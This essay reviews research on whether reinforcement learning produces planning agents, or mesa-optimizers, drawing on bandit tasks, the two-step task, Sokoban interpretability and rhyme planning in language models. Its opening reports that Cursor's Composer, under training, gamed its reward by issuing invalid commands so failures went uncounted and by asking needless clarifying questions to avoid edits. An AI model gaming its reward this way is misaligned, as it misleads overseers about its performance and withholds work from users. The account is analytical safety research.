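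Cursor's choice of what to score caused two problems in training Composer. At first, the company left out cases in which Composer tried to use a tool but wrote an invalid command. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because an invalid command kept the failure from being counted. Composer also avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. The company fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

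*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes outer loops as slow but tied to real outcomes, such as death or bankruptcy. An animal can't improve its reproductive success by having its failures left out of the count. Composer's outer loop depended on a measure that people had designed, and training reinforced behavior that exploited its gaps. Asking a clarifying question can be a sensible way to get information, but Composer was rewarded for asking even when the information wasn't needed. Someone who saw only the rising number of questions might have thought Composer was adapting better to users.

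Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. The reward would then reflect a finished piece of work, so it would cover something closer to the whole task. But a task could then last as long as the five-hour update cycle. If Cursor switched versions partway through, the weights would change during the task. In the animal analogy, the inherited settings would no longer stay fixed for a lifetime.

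## Does adapting within a lifetime require a planner?

In 2020 several writers on AI safety argued about whether Wang and Kurth-Nelson's model of the prefrontal cortex contained a mesa-optimizer. They agreed that its networks kept learning after the researchers froze the weights, but disagreed about whether this was evidence that the networks searched among options. The argument from animals makes the same inference, from learning to planning.

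### The dispute between Scholl and Shah

Adam Scholl began the argument with a summary of the model and of an interview with Matthew Botvinick, its senior author. Scholl called the model a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. He also took it as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce such systems, since the researchers had not set out to build a second learning algorithm.

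Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result follows from basic theory and didn't warrant the excitement. In a bandit problem the agent can't see which arm is better, so the best policy has to depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning usually finds a policy close to the best one on a task this simple. Anyone who knew both facts should have expected the network to try both arms and then settle on one.

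Shah also pointed out that the likelihood of mesa-optimization could mean two things. The first is the chance that a trained network will learn without gradient descent. Shah thought such learning was almost certain for any intelligent system trained by reward. The second is the chance that the network's weights encode a search algorithm. Shah thought the bandit results provided almost no evidence about this, because they showed only that the networks behaved well.

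Evan Hubinger agreed that the results were not evidence about internal structure. He and his colleagues had described the agents in Duan et al. and Wang et al. as the closest existing research had come to mesa-optimizers. But they did not claim that any existing system was one, because it is so hard to tell whether a network is searching.

One of Scholl's replies was that experienced machine-learning researchers had presented the finding as new, which would be odd if it were obvious. Shah had no good explanation for this, though he noted that the 2018 paper was written for neuroscientists. In any case, how surprised the researchers were has no bearing on how their networks work.

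Scholl also found it hard to imagine how the maze agent of Duan and colleagues could find its target so reliably without searching. The agent does search the maze, by walking around it, but a mesa-optimizer searches through possible actions or plans before it acts. Abram Demski, another participant, had earlier called the first kind of optimization *control* and the second *selection*. A thermostat is an example of control, because it regulates a temperature without considering alternatives.

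A better reply is that if dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex as the model describes, and if the prefrontal cortex plans, then training of this kind has produced a planner at least once. However, evolution, rather than this training, may have supplied much of what the brain needs for planning.

Scholl half-jokingly called himself a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search almost everywhere. Shah answered that if every fast learner counts as searching, any generally intelligent system trained by reward is a mesa-optimizer by definition. No experiment could then change how likely mesa-optimizers seem.

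The writer Gwern Branwen defended a different claim, that the networks had learned something sophisticated. A commenter had suggested that they might use a crude rule, such as choosing at random 10% of the time and otherwise picking whichever image had given the most reward in the last ten steps. Gwern replied that such a rule performs worse than the best strategy and would hardly need more than one neuron. On his reading of the research, the networks instead learn to keep a summary of everything in their past that matters for the next choice. He added that language models and a robot hand called Dactyl also learn with frozen weights.

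The experiments are still informative if Shah's argument is right. Only 14 of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's 50 networks mastered the Harlow task, so knowing the best policy isn't enough to predict what training will find. Demski added that a learner might be a safety concern even if it never searches, since it can adapt to new situations in ways its trainers didn't foresee. But neither point is evidence of planning, and planning is less necessary if Gwern's explanation is right, because a good summary of the past can be enough to act well.

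### Acting well with a few tallies

Suppose a network has to predict the tosses of a coin whose chance of landing heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is

m = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

The order of the tosses makes no difference, so h and n are all that the network has to remember. Statisticians call such numbers *sufficient statistics*. When the next result x arrives (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the new estimate is

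m + (x − m)/(n + 3)

This is the learning rule from the volatility experiment, with a learning rate that shrinks from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5 as evidence builds up. A network that does this calculation is *Bayes-optimal*, which means it makes the best possible use of its experience given how the tasks vary. It adapts to each new coin without considering any alternatives.

Choosing actions is harder, because an agent may have to give up reward to gain information. For example, suppose an agent has two slot machines and two pulls in total. The safe machine pays 0.55 points every time. The other pays 1 point with an unknown probability. That probability is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the machine pays 0.5 points on average. Using the safe machine twice earns 1.1 points.

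The agent can do slightly better by trying the unknown machine first. If it wins, which happens half the time, the estimated chance of winning again rises to 2/3, so it should stay. If it loses, it should switch to the safe machine. The expected total is

0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

A planner would work this out before pulling anything. A trained network needs only three reactions: start with the unknown machine, stay after a win and switch after a loss. Gradient descent can find these reactions by reinforcing whatever earned more over thousands of episodes. Training then compares the strategies, and the network only carries out the one that earned more. The same may be true of Wang and colleagues' agent that pulled an informative arm before the best one.

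Longer problems need more reactions, but the tallies keep the number manageable. With two arms that each either pay or don't, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible histories of 100 pulls, but only 176,851 possible tallies of wins and losses per arm. The best action is usually the same for similar tallies, so a network doesn't have to store each case separately.

DeepMind researchers have argued that training over many related tasks pushes a network with memory towards this solution, with the tallies stored in its hidden state. They later tested this by comparing trained networks with programs that kept the correct tallies. On simple prediction and bandit tasks, the two behaved alike, and each could approximately reproduce the other's internal states. This is evidence that the networks' memories held the right summary. The networks could also have made some further comparison of actions in the bandit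 tasks, but the results can be explained without this.

### Same behaviour, different calculation

Neuroscientists distinguish two ways of choosing actions. *Model-free* methods, which resemble habit, learn from experience how good each action is. *Model-based* methods, which resemble planning, use knowledge of where each action leads.

Jensen illustrates the difference with a small grid that has a cliff along one edge. An agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for falling off the cliff, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. One agent learns how good each *square* is. It predicts which square each move would lead to, then picks the move that leads to the best one. Another agent uses Q-learning, a model-free method that stores a value for each *move* from each square and picks the move with the highest value.

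With enough experience, the agent that predicts the next square and the Q-learning agent can learn the same shortest safe route, so an observer who saw only the finished route couldn't tell them apart. The predicting agent is a very limited planner, since it compares the consequences of its options one step ahead, while the Q-learning agent only looks up stored values. If someone swapped the left and right controls and gave the predicting agent the new rules, it could adjust at once, but the Q-learning agent would have to relearn its values.

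### The two-step task

Psychologists designed the two-step task to reveal this difference in behaviour. In the version that Wang and Kurth-Nelson used, each trial begins with a choice between actions A1 and A2. A1 leads to state S1 80% of the time and to S2 otherwise, while A2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. On each trial, the states have a 2.5% chance of swapping reward probabilities.

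Trials with an uncommon transition distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the agent chooses A1, makes an unlikely transition to S2 and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner repeats A1 because a reward followed it. A model-based learner now values S2 more, and it switches to A2 because A2 is more likely to lead there.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their network for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, froze the weights and tested it on 300 more episodes. The network switched its choice after a rewarded uncommon transition, as rats do in the same task. Outcomes from several trials back also influenced its choices.

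The researchers then compared the network's reward prediction errors with those of a model-based program and a model-free one run on the same trials. The model-based program's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.89). The two programs' errors partly overlap, and once the researchers removed the shared part from the model-free errors, the remainder accounted for practically none of the variation (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷). A model-free algorithm had trained the network, so Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggested that model-based behaviour in the prefrontal cortex might also arise from model-free training by dopamine. Scholl cited this line of work as evidence of look-ahead planning.

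### Habits that look like plans

Three years earlier, Akam, Costa and Dayan had raised a serious problem for this reading in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). They showed that in versions of the task like this one, an animal with enough practice can produce the model-based pattern without planning. It can infer from recent rewards which state is currently good, then follow a habit of choosing A1 when S1 is good and A2 when S2 is good.

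Some algebra shows how completely the habit can replace the plan here. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that S1 is the good state. The expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8p in S1 and 0.9 − 0.8p in S2. A planner combines these with the chances of reaching each state, and finds that A1 is better than A2 by

0.6 × [(0.1 + 0.8p) − (0.9 − 0.8p)] = 0.48(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above ½, so the planner always makes the same choice as an agent that simply picks A1 when S1 is probably good.

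For example, if p is ½ and the agent then receives a reward in S1, p rises to 0.9. Allowing for a possible switch before the next trial lowers it to 0.88. The planner uses this to calculate that A1 is worth about 0.68 and A2 about 0.32, while the habit uses only the fact that p is above ½.

The prediction errors don't settle the matter either. They depend on how much reward the network expects at each point, and in this task that expectation is a simple function of p and the current state. For the better first action it is

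0.5 + 0.24 × |2p − 1|

A network could learn this relationship directly, because the transition probabilities never changed, and its prediction errors would then match a planner's. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's model-based program also worked by tracking which state was good. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that the network tracked this hidden fact, but it can't show whether the network used it to plan or acted out of habit.

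The influence of earlier trials rules out only the simplest habits, such as reacting to the last outcome alone. Like a planner, an agent that infers which state is good would carry over information from several trials.

Changing the transitions as well would make the task harder to solve by habit, but not impossible. If A1 sometimes led mostly to S1 and sometimes mostly to S2, there would be two hidden facts and four combinations, each with its own best action. With ten such facts there would be 1,024 combinations. Planning becomes more attractive as the number of facts grows, because one procedure can handle every combination. Hubinger and colleagues gave the same reason for expecting search in diverse environments.

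### Sokoban

Better evidence of planning comes from looking inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. Whether a first move is good can therefore depend on what happens dozens of moves later.

Guez and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on a very large set of Sokoban levels by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a simulator or search procedure. Its memory was arranged in a grid, like the level, and it could run its recurrent layers several times before each move. It solved more levels when the researchers made it wait a few steps at the start. That suggests planning, since a table of fixed reactions would do no better with extra time.

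In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network with about 1.3 million weights. It often walked in circles at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. It did this less when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move, so the walking apparently gave it more time to compute. They could also predict its moves about 50 steps ahead from its activations.

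A prediction like this isn't proof of a plan, because activations can contain information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They worked in three stages:

- **Reading the plan.** They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.
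- **Watching it form.** They followed these predictions while the network computed. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and the network replaced routes that turned out not to work.
- **Changing it.** They altered the activations to represent a different route, for instance a longer way round in a level that also had a short cut. The agent then usually took the new route.

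The last stage is the most convincing, because it shows that the represented route helped determine the agent's actions. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Some parts of the network extend a route by one square at a time, which requires information about how moves work. The activation strength along a route acts like a score, and when routes compete, the stronger one survives. The network comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, although, unlike a textbook search program, it handles each box separately and has no single representation of a whole future position.

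### Planning without hidden change

Training on Sokoban produced an agent that plans, even though the game hides nothing that could change during an episode. The agent sees the whole level from the beginning, the walls and targets never move, and the boxes move only when the agent pushes them. A policy that ignored the past could therefore in principle play perfectly. So planning does not require the hidden change within an episode that the argument from animals starts with.

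Hidden variation between episodes isn't sufficient to require a planner either. In a bandit problem, something important is hidden and differs from one episode to the next, but an agent can play perfectly by keeping tallies and reacting to them. In the two-step task, the good state can also change in the middle of an episode, and a habit based on the inferred state still does as well as a planner.

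In the invented maze with a visible door, the agent could simply react to what it saw. A Sokoban agent can also see everything, but it can't tell what to do just by looking. It uses its memory to store unfinished calculations rather than facts it has discovered about the world.

Variation *between* episodes probably did matter, because a network trained on a single level could have memorised one sequence of moves. With hundreds of thousands of levels, learning a method that works on new ones is far more efficient than memorising each solution. But varied levels favour planning only because each level takes many moves to solve and mistakes can be permanent.

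The network's design also helped. A memory shaped like the board makes it easy to extend a route from one square to the next, and several rounds of computation per move give the network time to do so. The results show that gradient descent can produce a planner in one game with a well-suited network, but not how often it will.

### Learning a map and then using it

Some tasks require an agent to adapt and plan in the same episode. In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (2020), Ritter and colleagues placed agents in unfamiliar surroundings and gave them a series of goals. An agent had to discover the layout while pursuing its early goals, and could then use what it had learned to take short routes to later ones. One environment used street maps of real cities, including maps the agents had never seen in training.

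Existing agents with memory did poorly, even though the conditions seem ideal for the argument from animals. The map differed between episodes but stayed the same within each, and the goals changed, so no single route was enough. Ritter and colleagues concluded that the agents failed because they could not plan with the information they had gathered.

They then designed a network that could go over its memories several times before acting. It did two to three times as well as the next best agent and learned to find its way around new maps within a single episode. Its calculation resembled *value iteration*, a standard planning method that starts at the goal and works outwards. Places next to the goal get a high value, their neighbours get a slightly lower one, and so on until the values reach the agent's position.

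All the agents faced the same task and could have earned more reward by planning, but only the one with a suitable design learned to plan. So training may produce too little planning even when the task rewards both adaptation and planning. The network discovered the planning method itself, but the researchers had chosen a design that made such a method easy to learn.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) went further in that direction in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. Their recurrent agent explored a small maze for a hidden reward. After finding it, the agent started again from random places and tried to return to the reward as many times as possible before the episode ended. At any point the agent could either move or simulate a short series of moves, and the result of the simulation became an input to the network.

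Each move took 400 milliseconds of the agent's limited time and each simulation took 120, so a simulation was worth running if it saved more than 0.3 moves on average. Through training, the agent learned to simulate more when it was far from the reward, which is also when people playing the same game paused for longer. The agent became more likely to follow an imagined route that reached the reward and less likely to follow one that failed.

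The agent's hidden state stores the reward's location and takes in the results of simulations, so adaptation and planning share the same temporary state. The agent had to adapt to know where the reward was, and it simulated routes to work out how to get there. Jensen and colleagues gave the agent the ability to simulate, so their results are evidence about when planning is worth the time, not about whether it would develop without that help.

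### Plans inside language models

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may settle on a later word before reaching it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. The researchers broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that each correspond roughly to one concept.

When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word, the model often wrote a sensible line that led up to it. As in the Sokoban experiments, changing the internal plan changed the behaviour.

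The result shows that the model chose earlier words to fit a later one. It is less clear that the model compared consequences, as a planner does by definition. Two candidate rhymes were active at the same time, but the experiment didn't show that the model worked out how a line ending in each would read and then picked the better one. It may have selected the most strongly active rhyme and written towards it.

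Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, handles the same task differently. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) sets out tests for telling planning from improvising and reports that Gemma-2-2B improvised its rhymes. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar.

Model size seems to be part of the explanation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task required choosing between "a" and "an", which a model can do reliably only if it has some information about the upcoming noun. The larger models represented a word such as "accountant" in advance, and this representation caused them to write "an". In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

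None of these tasks involves a hidden fact that changes while the model writes. Pretraining may favour such plans simply because people choose many of their words to prepare for later ones. A model that can guess the rhyme a poet is aiming for will predict the middle of the line more accurately. If so, the pressure to look ahead comes from the structure of the text and would exist even if every context contained only familiar material.
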